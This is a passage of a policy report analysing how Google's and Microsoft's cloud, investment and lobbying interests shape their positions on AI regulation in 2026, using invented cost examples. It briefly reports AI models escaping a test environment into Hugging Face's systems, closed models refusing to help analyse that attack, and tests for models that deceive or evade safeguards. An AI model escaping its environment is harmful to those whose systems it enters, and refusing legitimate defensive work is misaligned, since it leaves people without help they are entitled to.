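In its May 2023 blueprint, Microsoft proposed that AI companies should "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". This meant licensed data centres, labels on AI-made content and customer checks for sensitive uses. The company that dealt directly with the customer, whether the developer, the host or the seller of an application, would have to know who that customer was.

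Scope probably explains most of the difference between that proposal and Microsoft's complaint a year later. The 2023 plan concerned a small class of models, while the Commerce Department's rule would have covered every foreign customer of basic cloud services, including people on free trials and users of services that only speed up websites. Microsoft asked for "targeted" checks in 2024, according to the headline of Friedman's article, so it still accepted the principle.

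The checks in California's SB 1047 applied only when a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, which made them much closer to Microsoft's idea than to the federal rule. The coalition that included Google's association still opposed them to the end, so their scope does not explain its opposition. BSA, which spoke for Microsoft, did not contest them. Google and Microsoft may simply have disagreed. Microsoft had already told Congress that it would accept such a duty, and Google had made no comparable offer. The coalition may also have objected mainly to a state making the rule.

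Checks that burden small cloud companies more than Azure would give Microsoft an advantage. That advantage would shrink if the checks drove away foreign customers, which is roughly what the associations expected from the federal rule. A duty limited to a handful of very large training runs would drive away hardly any customers.

### Customers abroad and the June withdrawal

Foreign customers were more seriously alarmed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Smith told Nolan that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and, when it refused, used export controls in a way that led it to withdraw the model in the United States as well as abroad. Legal experts doubted that the decision would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that customers use over the internet.

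Governments abroad concluded that they depended too heavily on the United States. A French politician compared the withdrawal to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost essential technology overnight. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, warned against relying on a few suppliers. Smith thought these critics had mistaken an attempt to stop everyone from using the model for an attempt to cut off foreigners. But he accepted that foreign customers need "certainty of supply", and he wanted "technology assurance" that covers access to both markets and supply.

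A cloud host can lose more business in such a dispute than the model's developer. A French hospital that has built a tool on Fable 5 through a cloud platform will complain to the cloud company, even though that company did not train the model or take part in the dispute. If the hospital then moves to a European host, it may take its databases and stored files with it, and possibly cancel its Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Anthropic would lose only the sale of a model. Losing 1% of Azure revenue alone would cost Microsoft about $330 million a quarter.

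When Smith asks for published criteria and a regulator with proper powers, he is also protecting products that have nothing to do with frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI also need foreign customers and presumably want predictable rules, but Microsoft has much more other business to lose in the same dispute. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said much the same as Smith on the same day. Salesforce builds AI into the software it sells to businesses around the world, so it too could lose customers over a decision about another company's model.

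### The open-weight letter

A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model cannot lose it in this way. On 24 July, a few weeks after Fable 5 returned, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models. The blogger Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft "shepherded" it. A dispute in Washington over powerful and popular Chinese open-weight models prompted the letter. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke out against a possible ban and shared the letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

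Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed at the start. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against restrictions because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An incident that month supports their argument. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security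 reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. Axios reports this alongside an objection from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody can revoke or update an open model after its release. The incident shows that closed models can be dangerous and unhelpful, but it doesn't answer Amodei's objection because it doesn't show what would happen if a criminal downloaded an equally capable model.

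A host has a financial reason to like open models because they are a complement to the computing power it sells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer pays $100 to use another company's closed model through Azure, and that Microsoft passes $60 to the developer and keeps $40 to cover computing and profit. If the customer switches to an open model, Microsoft has no developer to pay. Competition might then push the price down to $50, but Microsoft would keep all of it, which is $10 more than before for the same computing. The customer would probably also use more at the lower price. The letter says that open weights let organisations avoid "paying frontier-model prices for every task".

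Google's interest is more divided. It earns money from computing and publishes its own open-weight models, but a good enough open model also takes sales from Gemini. That may be why Google signed a weekend later than Microsoft, although so short a delay is very weak evidence.

Axios suggests that the way a company makes money helps predict its position on open models, with infrastructure companies in favour and frontier laboratories more sceptical. OpenAI is an exception, because it earns most of its money from closed models but still signed the letter, which commits nobody to releasing anything. Anthropic didn't sign, but its position is closer to the letter's than that suggests. According to Willison's summary of its reply three days later, the company said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but that it did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means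 training a model on the output of another. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, but they accept that unlawful copying from closed models needs a legal remedy.

The letter is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft wanted in 2023. A model that anyone can download and run on their own machines cannot be confined to licensed data centres, and a cloud host cannot check people who use the model elsewhere. Customer checks would still apply when a developer rents chips for training, but after release they would cover only users who rent from a host that performs them. Microsoft could answer that the licences it wanted were meant for the few most capable models and that most open models fall below that level, but the letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" without naming a level at which restrictions would be justified.

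### One wrong answer in a hospital

Larkspur, the fictional developer from the previous section, sells its model through a large cloud host. Tarn, a software company, builds the model into a tool that reads patients' records and suggests doses of medicine, and a hospital buys the tool. The tool fails to account for a patient's kidney disease and suggests five times the safe dose of a blood thinner. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient suffers a bleed that costs $2 million in treatment and lost earnings.

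The mistake may have begun anywhere along this chain. Larkspur's model may have misread the record. The host may have switched to a newer version of the model without warning. Tarn may have shortened long records before sending them, losing the line about the kidneys. The hospital may have told its staff that they no longer needed a pharmacist to check the doses. The patient cannot tell which of these happened, and the companies that know have little reason to tell her.

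Under American law she would normally sue the hospital, which owed her proper care. The hospital could try to recover the money from Tarn, but software contracts often cap what the seller owes at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays Tarn $50,000 a year, the hospital or its insurer would have to cover the remaining $1.95 million. The patient could also sue Tarn or Larkspur directly. But American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so she might have to prove that the company was careless, not just that the tool was defective.

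Frontier rules would give her nothing, because one bad dose is far from the catastrophes that SB 1047 and FARO were meant to prevent.

The EU's AI Act sets duties and fines, but the fines would go to the state. Victims would instead seek compensation under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products that go on sale after that date. The directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they took care. The maker of a defective component is liable as well, and neither can exclude its liability by contract. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, which would help a patient who can't see the logs.

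| Who pays if the model was at fault | Larkspur (developer) | Cloud host | Tarn (software maker) | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American law, with a capped contract | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | $50,000 | $1.95 million |
| SB 1047 or FARO | Nothing, as the harm is outside their scope | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing extra |
| EU AI Act | Possible fine, if it broke its own duties | Nothing, as a mere host | Possible fine, if it broke its own duties | Possible fine, if it misused the tool |
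| EU product liability directive | Up to $2 million, shared with Tarn | Nothing, unless its service was itself defective | Up to $2 million, shared with Larkspur | Only if it was careless |

A company that only develops models is nearly always in Larkspur's position and does best when liability stays with the other companies. Google and Microsoft can be in any of the companies' positions. Microsoft is in Tarn's position when it sells hospitals Dragon Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes, and it also hosts many of the real companies like Tarn. Moving liability from the developer to the software maker would therefore help Microsoft in one business and hurt it in another. Each of its businesses loses least when the hospital bears the cost, and ordinary contracts already tend to produce that result.

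### Developers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, focused on high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or running medical devices, and had no rules for general-purpose models. When governments and members of the European Parliament began to add such rules, Google and Microsoft lobbied over who should have to follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2023 that both companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, not on the model's developer. The group is hostile to both companies, but its account of their position is believable because BSA made a similar argument in California a year later.

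The final Act gave them about half of what they wanted. It defines the "provider" as the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which for the dosing tool is Tarn. Tarn must manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical documents, design it so that a person can oversee it, and have it assessed before sale. The hospital is the "deployer". It must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. (Elsewhere in this report, "deployer" covers both Tarn and the hospital.) These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

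Larkspur avoids the high-risk duties, as Google and Microsoft had hoped developers would. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, still apply to it. The host has no duties merely for running the model.

The Act also covers customers who repurpose a product. If the hospital used an ordinary chatbot to set doses, the hospital itself would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of Tarn's duties. This protects the maker of a general-purpose product such as Copilot from having those duties when customers put it to unusual uses.

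Google and Microsoft lobbied in Brussels for duties on deployers, which counts against the prediction that a diversified firm will resist such duties. The duties would have put little burden on the two companies at the time, because most of the deployers were their customers. They would burden Microsoft more now that so many offices have Copilot, since some will use it to sort job applications.

### Google's second track

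Google's June 2026 white paper proposes a similar division for the United States. FARO would deal with frontier models. For "widely-deployed AI", such as chatbots, Google thinks the government should mostly apply existing laws, amend them where they fall short, and judge what a system produces instead of how its developer built it. Smith took much the same view of applications in his 2023 testimony.

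Google wants some new duties on everyday products, including its own. Chatbots would have to remind children regularly that they are not talking to a person, avoid romantic or sexually explicit content, and pause to offer help when a user raises suicide or self-harm. The law would ban rewards designed to keep children using a chatbot. Google also wants Congress to require AI services to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, and one of the two methods it names is SynthID, its own technology. These rules would burden Google less than some of its rivals, because companies that sell AI companions make their money from emotional attachment, and companies without a marking system would have to build or adopt one. This is a mild case of raising rivals' costs, though the rules may still be good.

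Other requests on the same list would help Google directly. It wants courts to keep treating training on public web pages as fair use, which means lawful without permission or payment. It also wants quicker permits for power lines and power stations, which its data centres need.

The line between the two tracks is not entirely clear. Google describes everyday applications as running on less capable models, "below the frontier", but its search engine and chatbot use Gemini, and a hospital's dosing tool may too. If the track depended on the model used, much everyday AI would fall under FARO. Google seems to mean that the track depends on the type of harm, because FARO's tests would cover only cyberattacks and weapons. The dosing tool would then stay under medical and consumer law, however powerful its model.

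Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that Google's plan hides harms that build up slowly. Existing law usually depends on identifying a specific act, an injured person and an institution to blame, and with AI often none of these is clear. For example, when search engines and chatbots summarise a local newsroom's reporting, fewer people visit its website and its advertising income falls, though nobody has copied any single article. Gondwe also describes managers using software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision looks minor, but together they change who has power at work and who can challenge it. Gondwe wants rules on who may appeal against automated decisions, and on whether writers and artists can bargain collectively with AI companies.

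There is still a good case for Google's split. Judging whether a model would help someone build a virus takes different expertise from judging whether a dosing tool is safe, and the United States already has a regulator for medical devices. The two kinds of harm also need to be addressed at different times. A hospital can insure itself against dosing errors and compensate patients afterwards, and regulators can learn from many small errors. Nobody could pay for a pandemic, as Shavell's argument about companies with too few assets implies, so dangerous models have to be checked before they cause harm. A single body responsible for both would probably spend most of its time on whichever produced more complaints.

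That case works well for the hospital, where there is a victim, a known loss and an experienced regulator, but badly for the newsroom. Google proposes to judge copyright infringement by whether an output copies a work, so a newspaper that loses its readers to reworded summaries would have no claim. Google lets websites opt out of training and is testing ways to work with those whose content improves its answers, but it would still decide whether to pay them and how much.

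## Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and laboratories inside the firm

Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and a small part of Anthropic, and both firms rent computing power to the developers they have invested in. A frontier AI rule that helps or hurts OpenAI or Anthropic therefore also affects Google and Microsoft, through their cloud sales and the value of their stakes.

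### Shares and cloud contracts

Anthropic's preliminary filing for its November share offering projected that Google would own 13.7% of the company afterwards and Amazon 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The two holdings together were worth more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Google's stake was worth about $145 billion, or about eleven months of Alphabet's operating profit at its present rate.

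Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and Founder LLC was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Google can therefore profit from Anthropic's political choices without being able to make them. It has some commercial influence, however. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an option to buy more shares.

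Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is far smaller. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Part of the investment went into a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If Microsoft had invested the full $5 billion at that valuation, it would have received about 1.3% of the company, worth less than $15 billion at the November offering price.

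Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of the new operating company, worth around $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Computing the developer has agreed to buy from the investor |
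|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7%, about $145 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, about $155 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Probably about 1% | At least $44.9 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, around $135 billion | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to the three cloud companies. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the companies deliver that capacity. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment equals nearly two years of Azure's current revenue, and Anthropic's commitment to Google equals about one year of Google Cloud's.

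Cloud companies that host Claude resell it through their marketplaces, which supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. A rule that keeps Claude off the market therefore reduces their sales too.

Changes in a developer's value can also affect its shareholders' profits. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a higher valuation after a funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Operating profit excludes such gains, but a chief executive who has to explain quarterly results to investors will notice them.

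### How a rule on one company pays or costs another

Suppose a cloud host owns 14% of the fictional developer Larkspur. Larkspur pays the host $20 billion a year for computing, and the host keeps 35% of that as profit, about the same margin as Google Cloud's. The other figures are invented.

A first rule requires a licence that Larkspur can easily afford and some smaller competitors cannot. Larkspur gains customers, makes $2 billion more profit a year and rents another $1 billion of computing to serve them. The host, to which the rule may not have applied, gains $0.63 billion, made up of its 14% share of the extra profit ($0.28 billion) and the $0.35 billion it makes on the extra computing.

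A second rule makes every developer wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Larkspur's profit falls by $2 billion, and it rents $4 billion less computing. The host loses $0.28 billion through its shares and $1.4 billion through its cloud business, a total of $1.68 billion, which is nearly as much as Larkspur loses.

A minimum commitment would reduce the loss. If Larkspur had promised to pay for at least $18 billion of computing, it could cut its bill by only $2 billion. Larkspur's own profit would then fall by $4 billion instead of $2 billion, because it would be paying for computing it did not use.

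| Invented figures, billions of dollars a year | Larkspur's profit | Host's 14% share | Host's cloud profit | Host's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that small competitors cannot afford | +2 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.63 |
| 90-day wait | −2 | −0.28 | −1.40 | −1.68 |
| 90-day wait, with an $18 billion minimum | −4 | −0.56 | −0.70 | −1.26 |

The example doesn't account for the delay to the host's own model, or for other customers, who would probably rent the idle machines because computing is now so scarce.

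The shares also give Google less reason to want rules that burden Anthropic. If a rule moved a dollar of profit from Anthropic to Gemini, Google would gain a dollar but lose nearly 14 cents through its stake, and it might lose cloud sales too. This lowers R, the gain from rivals' higher costs in the earlier formula.

There is little sign that ownership has brought the companies' positions together, however. Google had already invested in Anthropic when it opposed SB 1047, a bill Anthropic leaned towards supporting. This summer Google signed the open-weight letter, but Anthropic did not. The money may matter more in the case of a general slowdown, because that would reduce every developer's demand for computing.

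### Hassabis's plan beside Google's white paper

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive when he published a plan for regulating frontier AI on 14 July 2026. He gave up that job on 5 August in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that he is now DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory.

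Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on his personal newsletter 19 days after Google's white paper. The essay also takes FINRA as a model. Hassabis signed it with his job title but did not mention the white paper.

| | Google's white paper, June | Hassabis's essay, July |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations at first, then by dangerous abilities | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks, which the body keeps updating |
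| Check before release | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | The body tests the model, which it receives up to 30 days early |
| Power to stop a release | None stated | None at first; later a model must pass before it can be deployed in the United States |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, including signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards |
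| Outside auditors | Check documents once a year, with tests of models possible later | Help the body to test models |
| Slowing development | Not mentioned | The body could coordinate a slowdown |
| Other AI | Existing law, with some new duties | Exempt from the scheme |
| Money | From industry | Mostly from industry |
| Duties on cloud hosts | None | None |

The main difference under Hassabis's plan is that outside specialists would have looked for the dangerous ability that Larkspur's own testers missed in the earlier example. The body would eventually write "held-out" tests, which developers never see in advance, so nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. Once passing became compulsory, Larkspur could not sell a model that failed.

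Like FARO, the plan does not cover a developer's own use of a model before release, although Hassabis would encourage laboratories to vet key employees and keep strong internal security.

Hassabis does not say what score on the tests in his plan would count as a pass, or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, so the voluntary stage could last for years. The plan provides for a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide that or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the slowdown.

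In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis also said that independent members would hold a majority on the watchdog's board, a safeguard missing from Google's paper. He hoped the watchdog would be running before the end of the year, but the administration's draft order to create a similar body has stalled.

On testing, Hassabis was closer to his rivals than to his own company. Altman had proposed an international forum to certify companies and countries, and Amodei had proposed a federal agency that could block a release. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and called this a break with the industry's habit of self-reporting. Google's white paper, published only weeks earlier, still relied on self-reporting.

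Open-weight models were another point of difference. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities and be beyond any government's control. He wanted open and closed models to face the same tests. Later that month Google signed the open-weight letter. The two positions are compatible, since the tests would apply to every model. But a compulsory test would probably restrict open models more than closed ones, because nobody can recall released weights.

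Google's policy chief, Kent Walker, had a chance to adopt the plan two weeks after its publication, in an interview on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on law and AI (Frazier and Walker 2026). He described Google's proposal as "light-touch regulation" and did not mention Hassabis. When the host, Kevin Frazier, asked whether recent incidents called for something as drastic as a kill switch, Walker replied that FARO would complement testing by government agencies and national laboratories, and that a lighter touch would keep American models competitive.

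Walker moved some way towards Hassabis's position. He compared FARO to Underwriters Laboratories, the company that tests electrical goods, and said FARO could "go in and assess" whether models met its standards. That sounds more like an examination than the yearly document review described in the white paper. But he did not propose giving FARO the power to hold back a model that failed.

### The call to slow down

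On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that laboratories should pace the development of frontier models. He warned that AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. He also argued that any slowdown should be no longer than the American lead over China, because a longer one would let Chinese projects overtake American ones.

Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's essay within an hour and Altman by 12:30 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the "details need working through" but "the direction is correct".

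Hassabis could support the direction without changing his position, since his July plan already allowed for a coordinated slowdown. But he did not endorse any particular measure or promise that Google DeepMind would train its next model more slowly, and he no longer ran the laboratory. Anthropic also made few promises. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company agrees in its filing to have outside evaluators work inside it but makes the rest of the pacing plan depend on the whole industry.

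Some of Google's safety staff had gone further than the company before September. In July, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking the government to make sure it could later control the pace of AI if models began improving themselves too quickly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety, was one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

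### Suleyman and Smith at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010 and has led Microsoft's consumer AI division, Microsoft AI, since 2024. He had argued for outside oversight before he joined the company. In October 2023 he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed in the Financial Times an international panel of experts, modelled on the one for climate change, to advise governments on AI. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control.

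His latest statement on rules came in an interview with Axios in the week of 30 November 2026, when he said that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He did not say in that sentence what the regulation should require.

Brad Smith has been much more specific, notably in October, when he raised the idea of requiring government approval for frontier models before release. Suleyman's statement does not conflict with this. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised Hassabis's July plan. Microsoft's strictest recent proposals have therefore come from the company's president, while Google's came from the head of its laboratory.

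Microsoft has had public disagreements over AI rules within the company. In 2025, its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, spoke against a ban on state AI laws while the company was reportedly lobbying for one.

### The appeals of 30 November

Several AI leaders used the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Monday 30 November, to ask for limits. Two days later VandeHei and Allen reported the appeals under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" The headline describes Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, but not Google or Microsoft.

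Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a 60-to-90-day pause before a new model may be used to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before each new step.

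Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He wrote that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". This was milder than his own July plan, which had named a body, a 30-day window and a test that models would have to pass. In these statements, neither he nor Suleyman asked anyone to stop or slow either company.

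David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Anthropic fits that description. Many of the custom models run on platforms such as Azure and Google Cloud, so the cloud companies would lose sales if the rules covered them. This may be one reason Google and Microsoft supported Amodei's general aim without endorsing his specific measures, although neither company has said so.

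### Different wishes or different audiences

Hassabis and Google's policy staff may disagree. In the 90-day example, most of the host's loss came through its cloud business. A laboratory has no cloud sales to protect, and a scientist who thinks that human-level AI is "only a few short years away" has a strong reason to want the power to slow down. The policy staff speak for a company that sells computing to Anthropic and many others. Such a disagreement would explain why the white paper leaves out the slowdown and the compulsory test.

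Another explanation is that Google has one position and presents it differently to the public and to legislators. The two documents share a model, a funding source and an exemption for ordinary AI, and neither puts duties on cloud hosts. Google's paper also says that in the longer term frontier developers "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits. The documents could therefore describe early and late stages of the same regulator. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and European officials, which would be strange for a dissenter within the company.

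But those briefings also weaken this explanation, because Hassabis and the white paper were addressing many of the same people in Washington. Different audiences can account for his warmer tone and his language about a new age for humanity, but not for why he said a model should have to pass an outside test while the white paper said a company should certify itself.

Outside researchers have had to choose between Hassabis's proposals and Google's white paper as evidence of the company's position. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' positions, using personal essays by Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg as sources for Anthropic and Meta but only the white paper for Google. That is reasonable, since Amodei and Zuckerberg run their companies and Hassabis does not run Google. Treating his proposals as separate from the company's position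 also means Google can gain goodwill from them without having to support them in a bill.

A real disagreement therefore seems more likely at Google, at least over compulsory testing and slowdowns. It would seem less likely if Google's lobbyists backed a bill that barred the sale of any model that failed an outside test. At Microsoft, Suleyman has said too little to show a disagreement with Smith, and what he has said suggests they agree.

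## Trade associations and the fight over state laws

Smith and Hassabis have argued for rules under their own names. Google and Microsoft also pay trade associations, which have done much of the arguing against state AI laws. These groups lobby for many companies at once, and their main demand is preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state laws. The dispute therefore tests two of the earlier predictions, that diversified firms want one rule for all their markets and that they let associations ask for it.

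### Dues and positions

Members of a trade association pay yearly dues, and its staff follow bills, write to legislators and testify on the members' behalf. TechNet, a network of technology executives, advertises a lobbying programme that covers all 50 states. Growing companies join such groups for support and to fight bills they oppose, according to Axios (2024).

Microsoft publishes some of what it pays trade associations. Its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, which covers the year to June 2024, shows that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce received the most, between $500,000 and $999,999. Of that, $283,500 went on lobbying or political activity, which American tax law does not let a company deduct. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) received between $100,000 and $499,000, including $81,375 for lobbying or political activity. Across all 20 associations listed, the non-deductible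 amounts total about $650,000. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft, and it gives the company a part in campaigns that other members help pay for.

A trade association looks for a position that most of its members can accept, and a member that cannot accept it has few options. ITI represents 80 companies, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), and its members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic left in September 2026 over what an ITI spokesperson called the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that Congress should not add three bills on AI chips to its annual defence bill (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). One of the three would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. ITI kept its position, so a single frontier developer evidently cannot veto the association's positions.

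Google "respects the independence" of the groups it funds and does not endorse their whole agenda, according to its *Transparency* page. Microsoft has a similar policy, but it reviews its memberships every year and refuses to support groups that spend heavily against its direct business interests. An association's letter is therefore poor evidence of either company's view of a particular clause, though it is better evidence when the association campaigns on the same subject for years and the company keeps funding it.

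The table shows the main associations in this dispute. Google's memberships come from its 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, and Microsoft's come from its 2024 list, the latest on its website. The exceptions are memberships taken from the associations themselves, where they name the company as a member.

| Association | Google | Microsoft | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Member | Not listed | Opposed SB 1047; wants one national standard |
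| BSA, for business software | Not listed | Member, according to BSA | Wanted SB 1047 amended; favours "precision" in preemption |
| TechNet | Member | Not listed | Backed the ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| ITI | Member | Member | Backed the ban; welcomed the House draft of June 2026 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Member | Member | Backed the ban; asked for a veto of SB 1047 |
| INCOMPAS, for internet and telecoms firms | Member, according to INCOMPAS | Member | Lobbied for the ban |
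| Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | Member | Not listed | Backed the ban; opposed SB 1047 |
| NetChoice | Member | Not listed | Backed the ban; asked for a veto of SB 1047 |
| Chamber of Progress | Member | Not listed | Argues that state AI laws drive innovation away |

A company marked "Not listed" may still be a member. BSA names Microsoft as a member (Chon, 2024, *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*), but Microsoft's list omits BSA, perhaps because another department pays the dues. Google publishes only the groups to which its policy team gives the most money, which may be why INCOMPAS is missing.

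Pure AI developers also join trade associations. OpenAI belongs to BSA, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have joined TechNet, where Google's Kent Walker has sat on the executive council. Membership alone therefore doesn't support the prediction that Google and Microsoft would rely on associations more than pure developers.

### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The clause reached far beyond frontier models, threatening existing state laws on deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the use of artists' voices. It would also have covered three frontier-model bills that *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared that summer: the bills that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a Michigan bill that would have required yearly outside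 audits.

On 18 June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. According to PYMNTS's summary of that report, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, the effort had split both the AI industry and the Republican party. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, was lobbying for the ban on behalf of its members, which included all four companies.

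The public record is clearer about Google than about Microsoft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including Google, Meta, ITI, TechNet, NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but not Microsoft. The list does not identify the measure being supported, but it is almost certainly the ban, because the list also includes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who were all campaigning for the ban at the time.

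A week after the Financial Times report, however, Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's lobbying in Washington, warned on the record of a future with "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). That is an argument for one national rule, but Humphries did not explicitly endorse a ten-year ban without one. The same article reports that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" in the fight.

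Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly took the other side. At the end of June, as the Senate prepared to vote, he told a seminar of AI researchers that a ban on regulation would hold the field back, and that guidance, regulation and reliability controls could help it move faster. He also thought scientists had a duty to explain this to officials who wanted no regulation. Microsoft thus let a senior employee contradict a position that newspapers had attributed to the company two weeks before. But Horvitz had advised President Biden on technology and was speaking as a scientist, so his remarks are not evidence that the company was divided over its lobbying.

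On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Some Republicans who opposed the ban had called it a gift to the largest technology companies, which helps explain why those companies preferred to have meat packers and restaurant suppliers alongside them on the committee's list.

### The order and the bills of 2026

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push against state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). OpenAI's involvement weakens the prediction that a wish for uniform rules would set diversified firms apart. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republicans again sought support for a ban in November. They failed, and Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order created the task force to sue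 states, and under it states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

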